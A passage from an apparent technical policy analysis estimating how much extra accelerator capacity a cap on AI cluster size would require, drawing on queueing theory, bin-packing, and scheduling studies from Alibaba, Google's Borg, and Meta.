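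In the example, the sealed clusters hold about 800 nodes of headroom in total. A single pool needs 71 if demands are independent, about 260 if their correlation is 0.1, and about 440 if it is 0.3. At 0.3, the pooled fleet needs roughly 1,690 nodes in all, so the sealed fleet, still at 2,050, is only 21% larger. The cap therefore adds fewer nodes when demands are correlated, because the uncapped fleet already needs more headroom.

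The daily cycle is the most familiar change in demand that customers share. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.12 billion requests to an inference platform over a year. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening by Greenwich time, especially on weekdays, and this pattern held all year even as total demand rose and fell. Other services draw most of their customers from one country. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports a sample in which 89% of requests came from within China. Pooling those customers can do little to flatten an afternoon peak that they all share.

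The daily cycle is predictable, so it is cleaner to treat it separately from random surges. An analyst can set $R$ to the average demand in the busiest hour, so that both fleets are sized to include the daily peak, and then estimate $\rho$ from the remaining random surges. If these are independent, the 55% still applies, relative to demand in that hour. Short surges in demand for different models do seem at least partly independent. *C2CServe* describes bursts that often coincide with other models' idle periods, making total demand smoother than demand for any one model.

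### What routing restores

All these losses come from sealed partitions. If the operator instead keeps one queue for all clusters and gives the next single-node job to any free node, the capped fleet performs exactly like the pool, because a single-node job never crosses a cluster boundary. The fleet then needs 1,321 nodes, and the whole 55% loss disappears.

Most operators would end up somewhere in between, since some customers might insist on their own clusters and some models might be loaded in only a few places. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *On the Power of (Even a Little) Resource Pooling*, studied a fleet of this kind. Each of many stations has its own stream of jobs and its own server, but a fraction $p$ of total capacity goes to a central server that always helps the station with the longest queue. Let $\lambda$ be the load, the share of total capacity that the jobs require. With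 no central server, the average queue grows like $1/(1-\lambda)$ as the load approaches 100%. With any central server at all, it grows like

$$\log_{\frac{1}{1-p}} \frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

At 99% load, the first expression gives a queue of 100 jobs per station, while the second gives about 21 if a fifth of capacity is shared. At 99.9%, the figures are 1,000 and 31. The expressions are unsuitable for sizing a real fleet because they are accurate only near full load and each station has one server, whereas a capped cluster has many nodes. Still, they give good reason to expect that an operator could seal most clusters, let the rest take the overflow, and recover much of the benefit of pooling.

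How the sharing is arranged also matters. In *Flexible Queueing Architectures*, Tsitsiklis and Xu (2015) gave each of $n$ queues access to only a few of $n$ servers. When the average number of links per queue grows faster than the logarithm of $n$, a well-chosen pattern of overlapping links makes delays vanish as the system grows. Dividing the system into separate modules is simpler but provably worse. For a capped fleet, this suggests loading each model into several clusters and varying the combination from one model to the next, so that when demand for one model surges, other models' work can move to many different clusters.

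Random routing, which Lucid Computing's design requires, loses most of this advantage. When a random stream of requests is split at random, each pod receives its own random stream and needs as much headroom as if it were sealed. Sending each request to the shorter of just two queues helps a great deal. Tsitsiklis and Xu cite an older result showing that this lowers the probability of finding at least $i$ jobs at a server from $\lambda^i$ under random routing to $\lambda^{2^i-1}$. At 90% load ($\lambda = 0.9$), the chance of five or more jobs drops from 59% to 4%.

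For inference, though, even random routing may waste little capacity, because one pod handles many requests at once. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that one L4, a small Nvidia GPU, could process 20 to 50 requests at once when running an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a pod of 72 GPUs would have room for 1,440 to 3,600 requests. If each request slot counts as a server in the square-root rule, the pod needs only 3% to 5% more capacity than its average load. Real traffic is burstier than the rule assumes, since a single customer's software may send hundreds of requests together. But the loss should still be far below 55% for a popular model that fills many pods.

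### Aegaeon and rarely used models

Rarely used models are harder to serve efficiently. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined an Alibaba marketplace that offered 779 models. About 94% of the models received only 1.35% of the requests, but because the operator reserved GPUs for each model, they tied up 17.7% of some 30,000 GPUs, or about 5,300.

Several models can take turns on one GPU, but this saves less capacity if each has to finish its current request before another can start. A model that receives $\lambda$ requests per second, each lasting $T$ seconds on average, is busy at a given moment with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$. In Alibaba's case, $\lambda$ was 0.037 and $T$ was 16.79 seconds, so the probability was 47%. A hundred such models would occupy about 47 GPUs to answer fewer than four requests per second in total, although a single GPU running one busy model can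 often handle several per second.

Xiang and colleagues' system, Aegaeon, switches models in the middle of an answer. It keeps the parameters of many models in the server's ordinary memory. After one model has produced a batch of tokens, the system pauses it, copies another model onto the GPU, and returns to the first before its user has read the text already generated. A switch takes less than a second. In a test with 16 GPUs, the system served 70 models. The paper's figure of seven models per GPU counts only the ten GPUs that generated answers. The other six processed the prompts, so the ratio across all 16 was about 4.4.

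Alibaba used Aegaeon in production to run 47 models that had previously occupied 1,192 GPUs. With Aegaeon, the models needed 213 GPUs, 82% fewer, and Xiang and colleagues observed no violations of service targets over 70 hours.

Almost all of this saving would remain under a cap. Of the 47 models, 28 run on one GPU and 19 run on four. Each running copy stays inside a single server, so the switching would work even with $K = 8$. The pool spans more than one region, but its 213 GPUs would fit into two clusters of 128.

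Suppose a regulator made Alibaba seal those two clusters. Average GPU utilization under Aegaeon was 48%. If the rest was headroom, it came to about 111 GPUs, and splitting independent demand in half would multiply it by $\sqrt{2}$, adding 46 GPUs. Alibaba would keep about 95% of the saving. If it had to seal every eight-GPU server separately, it would need about 670 GPUs in total by the same arithmetic and would keep roughly half the saving. Under a routed partition, it would keep essentially all of it.

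Slow outside links need not be an obstacle either. Models at Alibaba averaged 25.1 GB of parameters, and the paper's example server sets aside 640 GB of memory for parameters, enough for about 25 models. Two clusters of 16 servers each could together hold a copy of all 779 models, and the operator would use the outside link only to add or update models.

Like other improvements in sharing, Aegaeon therefore belongs in both $N_0$ and $N_K$.

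### Routing between regions

Requests for text can be served much farther away than the next cluster. Xia and colleagues used records of chatbot conversations to compare demand in five parts of the world. Load within a region varied over the day by a factor of between 2.9 and 33, but the total across regions varied by a factor of only 1.29, because the regions' afternoons come at different times. Enough machines for the global peak would cost 40.5% less than enough for each regional peak separately, so regions that cannot share would have to spend 68% more.

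That was a calculation from past traffic. In a live test with small GPUs in the United States, Europe and Asia, nine GPUs with routing between regions handled as much work as twelve without it. The test favored routing, because the American region had three times as many simulated users as either of the others but the same number of GPUs. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports a similar saving of up to 25% of GPU-hours in simulations of three American regions. However, the method combined routing with demand forecasts and automatic changes in the number of copies of each model, so routing alone accounts for only part of that saving.

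Commercial clouds have not captured all of this benefit. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) timed more than 900,000 requests to a small Claude model on Bedrock, Amazon's inference service, in August 2025 and January 2026. Typical responses were fastest from nearby data centers, but for users in London, Virginia and Oregon, the slowest responses (the 95th percentile) would have been faster from another continent. Network delays were steady in the second round of tests, so Martin and Dogar concluded that requests were probably waiting for busy GPUs. If so, customers were queuing in some regions while others had spare capacity.

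Operators are moving toward more sharing. Xia and colleagues noted in 2025 that Bedrock's automatic routing stayed within one continent. By August 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), customers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could choose routing within a geographic area or worldwide. A cap on fast links would allow both kinds of routing.

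Nixon and colleagues point out that spreading requests evenly works against reusing the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores during a conversation so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. In chat tests by Xia and colleagues, the system reused cached results for 11% to 17% of the text in prompts when it sent requests to GPUs in rotation, compared with 37% to 47% when the router looked for a GPU that already held the relevant cache.

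A cap makes the cache harder to move between clusters. According to Xiang and colleagues, one 13-billion-parameter model stores 800 KB for each token. At 125 KB/s, the cache for a 1,000-token conversation would take nearly two hours to reach another cluster, while the text would take 16 milliseconds, so the new cluster would process the text again. This is quick for a short chat, since an L4 needs about 0.3 seconds to process 512 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. At the same speed, a programming assistant's 100,000-token context would take about a minute. A sensible router would keep each conversation in its own cluster and send it elsewhere only when that cluster is full, as SkyLB does with regions.

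### Jobs that need several nodes at once

Routing works well for single-node jobs because no node stays idle while a job waits. *Stability for Two-class Multiserver-job Systems* (2020) points out that this guarantee fails when jobs need several servers at once.

The usual measure of load misses the problem. For a mix of job types, *Balanced Splitting* (2024) defines load in terms equivalent to $R/c$, with

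$$R = \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i d_i n_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the number of jobs that arrive per hour, $\alpha_i$ is the share of type $i$, $d_i$ is its average running time and $n_i$ is the number of nodes it needs. A load below 100% is necessary to keep the queue from growing forever, but it does not rule out fragmentation.

An uncapped fleet avoids much of this problem through size alone. *Zero Queueing for Multi-Server Jobs* (2020) derives conditions under which waiting disappears as the number of servers grows, even when jobs need many servers and start strictly in order of arrival. A capped fleet can grow only by adding clusters, so a job that needs 8 nodes still requires 8 free nodes in the same 16-node cluster.

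In the earlier example, 1,321 nodes are split into about 83 clusters with a shared queue. On average 71 nodes are free, fewer than one per cluster. If they are scattered at random, at least one cluster has four free nodes only about half the time. The chance that any cluster has eight is about 1 in 20,000, so a job for 64 accelerators, which needs eight nodes, would almost never start on arrival. In a single pool, it could start at once on any 8 of the 71.

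## Fitting jobs of different sizes into capped clusters

Those odds assume that the free nodes are scattered at random, but a good scheduler would avoid this. If it packed the running jobs as tightly as possible, the 71 free nodes would form four empty clusters with 7 nodes left over. Eight 8-node jobs could then start at once, as many as in a single pool. An operator can come close to this only if its job sizes pack well into its clusters, or if it can move jobs after they have started.

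Mathematicians call this kind of problem bin packing: fit items of various sizes into as few bins of a fixed size as possible. The jobs are the items and the capped clusters are the bins. Gang scheduling makes the items rigid, since a job can't start with only some of its accelerators. Ao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RingStitch*, give a condition for racks of TPUs that applies equally to capped clusters. If cluster $i$ has $f_i$ free accelerators and a job needs $d$, fragmentation blocks the job when

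$$\max_i f_i < d \le \sum_i f_i.$$

No single cluster has enough room, although the fleet as a whole does.

No known method finds the best packing quickly for every large set of jobs, so schedulers rely on simple rules. A common one, best fit, puts each job into the fullest cluster that still has room for it. The order of placement matters too. *Scepsy* (2026), which describes a system for serving several language models together, warns that small pieces placed first can spread out and leave no group of linked GPUs free for a larger piece. Its scheduler therefore places the most constrained pieces first. A cloud company has less control over the order because it doesn't know which jobs will arrive next.

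### The remainder in each cluster

Suppose every job needs $s$ accelerators. A cluster of $K$ accelerators can hold $\lfloor K/s \rfloor$ such jobs, where the brackets mean rounding down, so the share of the cluster that the jobs can use is

$$u = \frac{\lfloor K/s \rfloor \, s}{K}.$$

A cluster of 128 accelerators can run two 48-accelerator jobs, which leaves 32 accelerators, or 25%, idle. A pool of 12,800 can run 266 such jobs and also leaves 32 idle, but that is only 0.25% of the pool. The remainder is always smaller than one job, so it is a small share of a large pool. Splitting the same pool into a hundred capped clusters leaves 32 accelerators idle in each, or 3,200 in total.

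| Size of job | Stranded, K = 72 | K = 128 | K = 256 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 44% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| 48 | 33% | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 64 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 72 | 0% | 44% | 16% | 2% |
| 96 | Does not fit | 25% | 25% | 6% |

The worst case is a job slightly larger than half a cluster, which strands almost the other half.

*InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same remainder to compare designs for GPU racks. In its simulations, racks of 36 and 72 GPUs typically waste 11% of their GPUs when a model needs groups of 16 or more joined by the fastest links. A cap of 72 GPUs would not add this loss, because the racks already impose it and it belongs in $N_0$. The cap would add a remainder only for jobs that now span several racks.

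The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a scheduler that assigns 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to the main job. The remaining eight run low-priority work that doesn't need a particular position in the network, and they also serve as spares.

### Small jobs as filler

Smaller jobs can do the same in a capped cluster. Suppose the permitted work needs $D$ accelerators in total, a fraction $f$ of it is in jobs of size $s$, and the rest is in jobs small enough to fit into any gap. The large jobs alone take up clusters with a total of $fD/u$ accelerators, so the extra capacity the fleet needs is

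$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{f}{u} - 1\right).$$

With jobs of 48 accelerators and a cap of 128, $u$ is 0.75. The operator would need 33% more accelerators if all the work were in jobs of 48, and 20% more if 90% of it were. If the share were 75% or less, the operator would need no extra accelerators, because the small jobs would fill every gap.

Whether an operator has enough small jobs to fill the gaps depends on its business. On Meta's research clusters, jobs smaller than one server used less than a tenth of the GPU time. Alibaba has far more small jobs, since most of its inference runs in copies that fit on one server. Shou and colleagues agree that small jobs such as inference can reduce fragmentation, but object that a company short of GPUs for training does not want to give any to small jobs. This objection is weaker under a cap, because the cap is meant to stop the largest training runs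 anyway.

A cap can also make large jobs wait longer for small ones to finish. Suppose a fleet of 12,800 accelerators is full of 32-accelerator jobs, with exponentially distributed running times averaging five hours, when a top-priority 128-accelerator job arrives. In a single pool, it can start once any four of the 400 running jobs finish, which takes about three minutes. Under a cap of 128 accelerators, it needs an entire cluster. If the scheduler picks one and stops placing new jobs there, the last of its four jobs finishes after 10.4 hours on average, and the accelerators freed earlier sit idle for a total of about 690 accelerator-hours.

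Preempting low-priority jobs would avoid most of that wait. Without preemption, the operator has to choose between leaving accelerators idle and delaying large jobs. The queueing rule can make a large difference, at least in simulation. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (Mamirov, 2025) simulated 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs and found that only 12 waited more than half an hour under a rule that combined a job's length, its size and the time it had already waited, compared with as many as 156 under simple rules such as arrival order or shortest job first.

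### Powers of two

The zeros in the table come from job sizes that divide the cluster size exactly. If the cap and all the job sizes are powers of two, a scheduler that places the largest jobs first fills every cluster except possibly the last.

Real jobs often have such sizes. Zhou and Wu (2026) explain in *COMPASS-ABS* that engineers usually split a model over 2, 4 or 8 GPUs, and that the standard methods for combining results across GPUs work best with powers of two. They examined two records of training jobs, GFS and Venus. Pieces needing 3, 5, 6 or 7 GPUs made up 0.05% of the job pieces that had to fit on one server in one record and 0.44% in the other.

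These figures cover sizes within a server, but a cap of 128 would apply to the whole job. A training job may well consist of six pieces of 8 GPUs each, for a total of 48. In the Beam scheduler, for example, each job specifies units of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 machines but may request any number of units. An analyst therefore needs the sizes of whole jobs from the operator's own records.

A regulator could still avoid some waste by choosing the cap carefully. A cap of 100 GPUs allows twelve eight-GPU servers, or 96 GPUs, and a third of those are left over when the cluster runs a 64-GPU job. One such job would fill a cluster capped at 64 GPUs, and two would fill a cluster capped at 128.

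### Measuring fragmentation

Free accelerators count as fragmented only in relation to the jobs that might use them. Weng, Yang and colleagues, in *Beware of Fragmentation*, built a measure on this idea. For each type of task $m$, they count the free GPUs on a node that the task could not use, $F(m)$, and then average over the workload:

$$F = \sum_m p_m F(m),$$

where $p_m$ is the share of tasks of that type. The same formula works for a capped cluster. Suppose it has 32 free accelerators, and 80% of jobs need 32 or fewer while 20% need 48. Its expected fragmentation is 0.2 × 32, or 6.4 accelerators. Weighting the jobs by GPU-hours instead of by number would give the large ones their proper importance.

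A cruder measure counts free capacity as fragmented only if no task could use it. In simulations by Weng and colleagues, this measure stayed below 5% until the cluster was nearly full, because some tiny task could almost always fit. An operator that relied on this measure would underestimate how much a cap affects large jobs.

Neither measure separates fragmentation that a better scheduler could remove from fragmentation that no scheduler could. Zhou and Wu separate the two by counting partial nodes, which have at least one job and at least one free GPU. In one of their examples, a node is running a single 4-GPU piece when two 5-GPU pieces arrive. Neither fits beside it, so each takes a new node, and the cluster ends up with three partial nodes under any scheduler. In another, a job ends and frees 4 GPUs on each of two full nodes. Both partial nodes are avoidable because the scheduler could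 move the remaining work onto one node and empty the other.

Let $F^{\pi}$ be the share of the cluster's $N$ nodes that are partial under a scheduler $\pi$, and $F^{*}$ the smallest share that any placement of the same running jobs could achieve. Zhou and Wu call $F^{*}$ inherent fragmentation and define scheduler-induced fragmentation as

$$\text{SIF}^{\pi} = F^{\pi} - F^{*}.$$

Their scheduler keeps this below a fixed limit by rounding awkward sizes up. It gives a 3-GPU piece a slot of 4, and a piece of 5, 6 or 7 a slot of 8, and fills the gaps with 1-GPU pieces. Each time a job arrives or leaves, it moves running work to close any new gaps. They prove that at most two partial nodes then remain in the whole cluster, so

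$$\text{SIF}^{\pi} \le \frac{2}{N},$$

provided that there are enough 1-GPU pieces to fill the slots:

$$p_1 \ge p_3 + 3p_5 + 2p_6 + p_7.$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of running pieces that need $g$ GPUs, and each coefficient is the number of fillers that a piece of that size requires. The condition held throughout all 552 replays of days from the GFS record and throughout 487 of the 564 from Venus.

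Zhou and Wu compared their scheduler with six others during periods when jobs were waiting. Compared with the best of these, it raised the share of GPUs in use by at least 0.7% on the Venus record and 2% on the GFS record, and shortened the average time to finish a job by 212 and 135 seconds, respectively. On a real cluster of 32 GPUs, the gains were 16% and 736 seconds. The gains on the two large records were modest because the other schedulers already packed jobs fairly well most of the time.

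The advantage was much clearer when many large jobs were waiting. In one 90-minute stretch of the GFS record, over 90% of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 empty nodes. Five of the competing schedulers had 60 to 80 avoidable partial nodes and the sixth had 25 to 50, which left only 20 to 30 nodes empty. Large jobs stayed blocked throughout under these schedulers, although more than enough GPUs were free. Zhou and Wu's scheduler never had more than two avoidable partial nodes, and its blocking lasted about ten minutes in total.

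A cap changes both parts of this measure. If a capped cluster is the bin and a node is the unit, a hundred clusters that each run two 48-accelerator jobs are all partly full. If only jobs of that size are waiting, no rearrangement would help. The cap makes this fragmentation inherent, whereas a single pool would have almost none of it.

The guarantee on the avoidable part also weakens. In an appendix, Zhou and Wu extend their method to larger groups of linked GPUs made of several eight-GPU boards. The limit within each group is then 2 divided by the number of boards. For a single pool of 1,600 nodes, the original limit is about 0.1%. For each of a hundred clusters of 16 boards, it is 12.5%, and it doesn't shrink as the operator adds clusters. The 12.5% is a maximum, not a forecast. Zhou and Wu support the extension with a proof sketch but no experiments.

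### Why GPUs go unused at Alibaba

Records from Alibaba show how much fragmentation a large operator has before any cap. Li and colleagues identify four causes:

- Several small models share a GPU and leave a fraction of it that no other job can use.
- A job takes only some of a node's GPUs and leaves too few for the next job.
- A node has free GPUs but has run out of ordinary processor cores (CPUs) to feed them.
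- A job needs all its GPUs under one network switch, and the free ones are under several.

Unused fractions of GPUs used to be a serious problem at Alibaba. Weng and colleagues describe a cluster there of about 6,200 GPUs that could accept no more work even though the equivalent of 500 GPUs was free. On 92% of its nodes, less than one whole GPU was free, and about half of the waiting tasks needed at least one.

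By the 2026 study this waste had become negligible, because fractional requests accounted for only about 2% of requested GPUs. The other causes remained. Of the idle GPUs, 5% were unusable for a request of one GPU with 8 CPU cores, 17% for eight GPUs with 64 cores, and 28% for eight GPUs with 128 cores. The main problem for medium-sized requests was GPUs left over on partly filled nodes, and for the requests with the most CPUs it was a shortage of cores.

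All of this waste occurs inside individual servers, so a cap of 128 would not change it, and it counts in both $N_0$ and $N_K$. Only the requirement for a single switch resembles a cap.

### Alibaba's locality test

In Alibaba's network, each access switch connects 32 to 64 nodes, or about 256 to 512 GPUs. A job can span several switches, but many users insist on keeping all its GPUs under one because communication is faster. Using a single switch raised bandwidth by 27% in a benchmark of the operation that combines gradients.

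Li and colleagues counted how many 128-GPU jobs, with 12 CPU cores per GPU, the fleet's idle capacity could host, first when jobs could span switches and then when each job was confined to one switch. They repeated the count for 256-GPU jobs. The L20 is another Nvidia chip, and XPU-A comes from a different vendor, which the paper does not name.

| Chip | 128-GPU jobs, across switches | Within one switch | 256-GPU jobs, across switches | Within one switch |
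|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| L20 | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| H20 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| XPU-A | 87 | 77 | 42 | 31 |
| Any mixture | 144 | 94 | 70 | 35 |

This is close to an experiment on a routed partition with a cap of 256 to 512. The scheduler could use any switch, but no job could span two. The restriction eliminated 47% of the possible 128-GPU jobs and 73% of the 256-GPU jobs on H20s, and all of them on A100s.

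Those percentages greatly overstate the capacity lost to a cap, because they are shares of leftover capacity. At 128 GPUs each, the 15 lost H20 jobs would have used 1,920 GPUs, about 7% of the roughly 26,000 H20s in the fleet. For the mixture, the 50 lost jobs of the same size would have used 6,400 GPUs, or 4% of the fleet. Smaller jobs could still have run on these GPUs.

The test also captures the fleet at one level of load, after a scheduler had placed the existing jobs under different rules. Suppose a tenth of the accelerators are free in a hundred clusters of 128. If they are spread evenly, each cluster has about 13 free and none can take a 128-accelerator job. Packing the same work into 90 clusters would leave room for ten such jobs. Under a permanent cap, an operator would have good reason to try to pack jobs this way. Alibaba had less reason to keep any one switch clear because many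 jobs could extend across switches.

In one respect, though, the test is less restrictive than a cap of 128. A 128-GPU job needs a quarter to a half of one of Alibaba's switch groups, but it would need every accelerator in a cluster capped at 128. The results are good evidence that boundaries hurt jobs close to the limit, and that the effect is greatest for scarce chips. They do not provide a value for $c(K)$. Estimating it would require an experiment like the one in which Google divided its server clusters.

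### Moving jobs to make room

Alibaba regularly empties partly filled nodes by moving their running jobs to other nodes. Its program takes a snapshot of the fleet, divides the nodes at random into groups of about 500, and works on all the groups in parallel. Within each group, it starts with the nodes that have the fewest tasks, since they are the easiest to empty, and looks for another node with room for each task.

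If no node has room, the program tries to make room through a series of moves that Li and colleagues call an ejection chain. In their example, emptying node 0 means finding a new place for job 1. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 together have enough free GPUs for it, but no single one does. The program plans to move job 7 from node 2 to node 3, job 3 from node 1 to node 2, and then job 1 from node 0 to node 1. It limits each chain to a depth of three. After going through all the groups, it makes a new random division and repeats the process up to five times, although it gains little after the third round.

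About 40% of Alibaba's tasks are too important to the business to move. For the others, the system starts a new copy at the destination before it stops the old one, so users see no interruption. The program takes under two minutes to compute its moves. An exact calculation would be far too slow, since it took about five minutes for 25 nodes and two days for 100.

In a replay of two months of records, the program reduced the number of partly filled nodes by 20.2%. A partly filled node may have one free GPU or seven, so this doesn't mean the program recovered 20% of the fleet's capacity or of its idle GPUs. But emptying whole nodes does help large jobs, and under a cap an operator could use the same method to empty whole clusters.

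The difficulty in moving a training job between capped clusters would be transferring its saved state, which the job needs in order to resume. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the parameters alone take up 16 GB at two bytes each, and the running averages that the optimizer keeps to guide training usually make the saved state several times larger. Sending just the parameters to another cluster would take about 36 hours at Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s, four and a half hours at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s, and two minutes at Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s. Zhou and Wu measured an average of 8 seconds for an entire move on their own cluster, which had no such limit.

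Inference is much easier to move. If the destination already stores the model, the operator can start a copy there, send new requests to it, and shut down the old copy once it has finished its answers, so hardly any data has to cross the boundary. A sensible operator would therefore leave training jobs where they are and move inference around them. With Scher and Thiergart's pods, the operator could also postpone any moves of training jobs until the supervised periods of normal speed, perhaps every 48 hours. A job that arrived just after one of these periods might have to wait two days for a move that Alibaba's program could plan in minutes. A sealed partition would rule out all of these moves.

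### Moving the boundary

A reconfigurable partition could avoid the transfer by changing which nodes belong to a cluster. Google's TPU clusters can already do something similar with optical switches, which *TPU v4* (2023) reports can change connections in milliseconds and completely isolate one customer's chips from another's. Google built the switches for speed and flexibility. To enforce a cap, a regulator would also need assurance that the operator could not use them to join groups into a cluster larger than the cap.

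Usable capacity would also depend on how finely the operator may redraw cluster boundaries. Ao and colleagues simulated a cluster of 150 racks with 64 TPU chips each. They compared a rule that gave jobs too big for one rack only completely empty racks with a finer rule that let those jobs combine free chips from partly occupied racks. At 95% load, with many jobs of 40 to 56 chips, the finer rule raised the share of chips in use from 89.5% to 94.5% and cut the average wait from 2.2 hours to 0.2. An operator limited to 89.5% would need roughly 6% more chips for the same work.

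They chose that mix of jobs to produce fragmentation. With a mix modeled on real production, waiting times were nearly the same under the two rules. The simulated switches also reconfigured instantly and never failed, and job size had no limit. The results support letting operators draw boundaries through partly used racks if their jobs often take up most of a rack, but they give little reason to expect a large benefit elsewhere.

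The simulation also included schedulers that kept every job within one rack. In the three mixes with the most fragmentation, these schedulers left 70% to 84% of the demand unserved. That unserved demand includes jobs larger than a rack, which could never start, so most of it does not measure how a cap of 64 would affect jobs that fit under the cap.

### Different kinds of chip

Small jobs can fill gaps only if they can run on the chips that are free. Nearly all of Alibaba's jobs specify a chip model, and each access switch connects chips of only one model. A100s make up 2.8% of the fleet, or about 4,350 chips. A cap of 128 chips would divide them into 34 clusters.

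The filler formula therefore has to hold for each chip model separately. Suppose an operator has equal amounts of work on two models. Jobs of 48 make up 90% of the work on the first and 10% on the second, and small jobs make up the rest. If the chips were interchangeable, jobs of 48 would make up half the total work, and a cap of 128 would require no extra chips. But the second model's spare filler can't run on the first, so the first needs 20% more chips and the fleet needs 10% more overall.

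Something like this could happen at Alibaba. Generative models account for 92% of the work on its H800s, one of its most powerful chips, while older and usually smaller models dominate on its A10s and L20s. But an operator would most need small jobs to fill gaps on the chips where large jobs are most common. Rules that restrict some clusters to text, or to one customer, would further divide the small jobs available for each type of chip.

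Operators can reduce some of this loss by making their chips more interchangeable. XPU-A lost only 10 of its 87 possible 128-GPU jobs in the locality test, largely because fewer users wanted it and more of it was free in large blocks. Alibaba's engineers then rewrote some of the software that runs language models on XPU-A, and high-priority jobs requested 2.5 times as many of the chips as before.

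## Testing a partition on a real workload

The calculations for headroom and packing each cover one source of loss, but a real fleet has both, along with jobs that will run only on certain machines. The most direct way to find the combined loss is to divide up a real workload and count the machines it then needs. Google did this in 2015, for ordinary servers rather than accelerators.

### Google's Borg experiments

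Borg is the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. It manages the machines in groups called cells, and each job has to run within one cell, much as a cap would confine it to one cluster. Cells are far bigger than the proposed clusters, though. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, put the median at about 10,000 machines. To find out what smaller cells would cost, they used a method they call cell compaction:

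1. Take a snapshot of a working cell, with its machines and all its jobs. Theirs date from 2 p.m. Pacific time on October 1, 2014.
2. Load it into a simulator that runs Borg's own scheduling code.
3. Remove machines at random, which keeps the mix of machine types about the same.
4. Discard the old placements and pack all the jobs again from scratch.
5. Repeat the removal and packing until the jobs no longer fit. The smallest size at which they did fit is the result of the trial.
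6. Run 11 trials with different random choices and take the 90th percentile, roughly the second-largest result.

The researchers chose the 90th percentile over the average because an administrator wants to be reasonably sure that the work will fit. They also let up to 0.2% of tasks go unplaced if only a handful of machines could run them, and found that this gave repeatable results.

The team tested 15 cells, leaving out test cells, special-purpose cells and any with fewer than 5,000 machines. To simulate a partition, they shuffled each cell's jobs and assigned them in turn to 2, 5 or 10 smaller cells. Together, the smaller cells needed significantly more machines than the original cell, but the paper shows the amounts only in charts. The scale ends at 80% extra machines in the chart of five example cells and at 250% in the chart of all 15, so the charts give only loose upper limits.

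In one related test, giving production services and batch jobs separate cells required 20% to 30% more machines in the median cell. Production services reserve capacity for rare surges, and in a shared cell Borg lets batch jobs use most of it. *Cluster management at Google with Borg* (Wilkes, 2015) attributes the system's efficiency to this reuse and to sharing in general. In the other test, giving a private cell to every user with at least 100 tebibytes of memory in use required 20% to 150% more machines and 2 to 16 times as many cells.

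Compaction measures how many machines a workload needs but not how fast they run, so Verma and colleagues also checked whether sharing slowed jobs down. Processor performance was about 3% worse in shared cells than in dedicated ones. A small Borg program that runs on every machine was 1.19 times as fast in dedicated cells, but this measure gives too much weight to lightly loaded machines. If it were right, the slowdown would nearly cancel the smallest savings from avoiding private cells. Verma and colleagues concluded that sharing still saved money.

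### From servers to accelerators

The sub-cells in the partition test were still large. A tenth of a 5,000-machine cell is 500 machines, while a cap of 128 accelerators allows only 16 eight-accelerator nodes. The cap would have to be around 4,096 accelerators, or 512 nodes, to produce clusters of similar size.

Google also fixed the number of sub-cells but let their size vary. If a huge job landed in one sub-cell, compaction could leave that sub-cell with more machines. A capped cluster can't grow, so the test provides little evidence about jobs close to the limit. Such jobs can matter a great deal. In *Borg*, Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) found that 1% of jobs in records from 2019 used more than 99% of the resources.

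Borg's tasks were much easier to pack than accelerator jobs. A fifth of the batch tasks requested less than a tenth of a processor core, and Borg mostly placed tasks one by one, so a job with a thousand tasks could fit into a thousand small gaps. A training job that needs 64 accelerators at once can't be placed piece by piece. In this respect, the experiments probably understate the loss for accelerators.

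Other features of the tests point the opposite way. The tests assigned each job to a fixed sub-cell, as in a sealed partition, so a job could not go to a neighboring sub-cell that had room. A routed partition would avoid some of that loss. Borg also gains from a kind of sharing that accelerators mostly lack. By 2019, according to Tirmazi and colleagues, Borg had promised jobs well over 100% of its machines' resources, because most jobs use less than they request. An operator can't do this with a GPU whose memory one language model has already filled.

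Each test also packed only the jobs from a single moment, so it left out the spare capacity that sealed clusters need as jobs start and finish. The experiments are good evidence that dividing a workload means it needs more machines, but none of their percentages should go into an estimate for accelerators.

Google did not keep enlarging its cells, which averaged 12,600 machines in 2011 and 12,000 in 2019. Verma and colleagues say the main argument against larger cells is that independent cells keep an operator's mistake or a spreading failure within one cell, rather than any limit on the scheduler. Google evidently saw a benefit in some separation that a count of machines does not measure.

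### Meta's move to a global queue

Meta went in the opposite direction, from separate regions to a shared queue for training jobs. Its engineers used to choose a data center region by hand, then store their training data and run their jobs there. Some regions built up long queues while others had idle GPUs. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the most overloaded region, high-priority jobs' demand for GPUs was 2.63 times the supply. After Meta automated the placement of data, the highest ratio of demand to supply in any region fell to 0.98, and the ratio's standard deviation across regions fell from 0.76 to 0.30.

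The ratio of 2.63 applies to the overloaded region, not the whole company. If that region held a tenth of the fleet and every other region had enough GPUs, serving its high-priority jobs locally would have taken 1.63 times 10%, or about 16%, more GPUs overall. Some of the imbalance came from engineers choosing badly, and an operator who planned sealed clusters centrally could probably do better.

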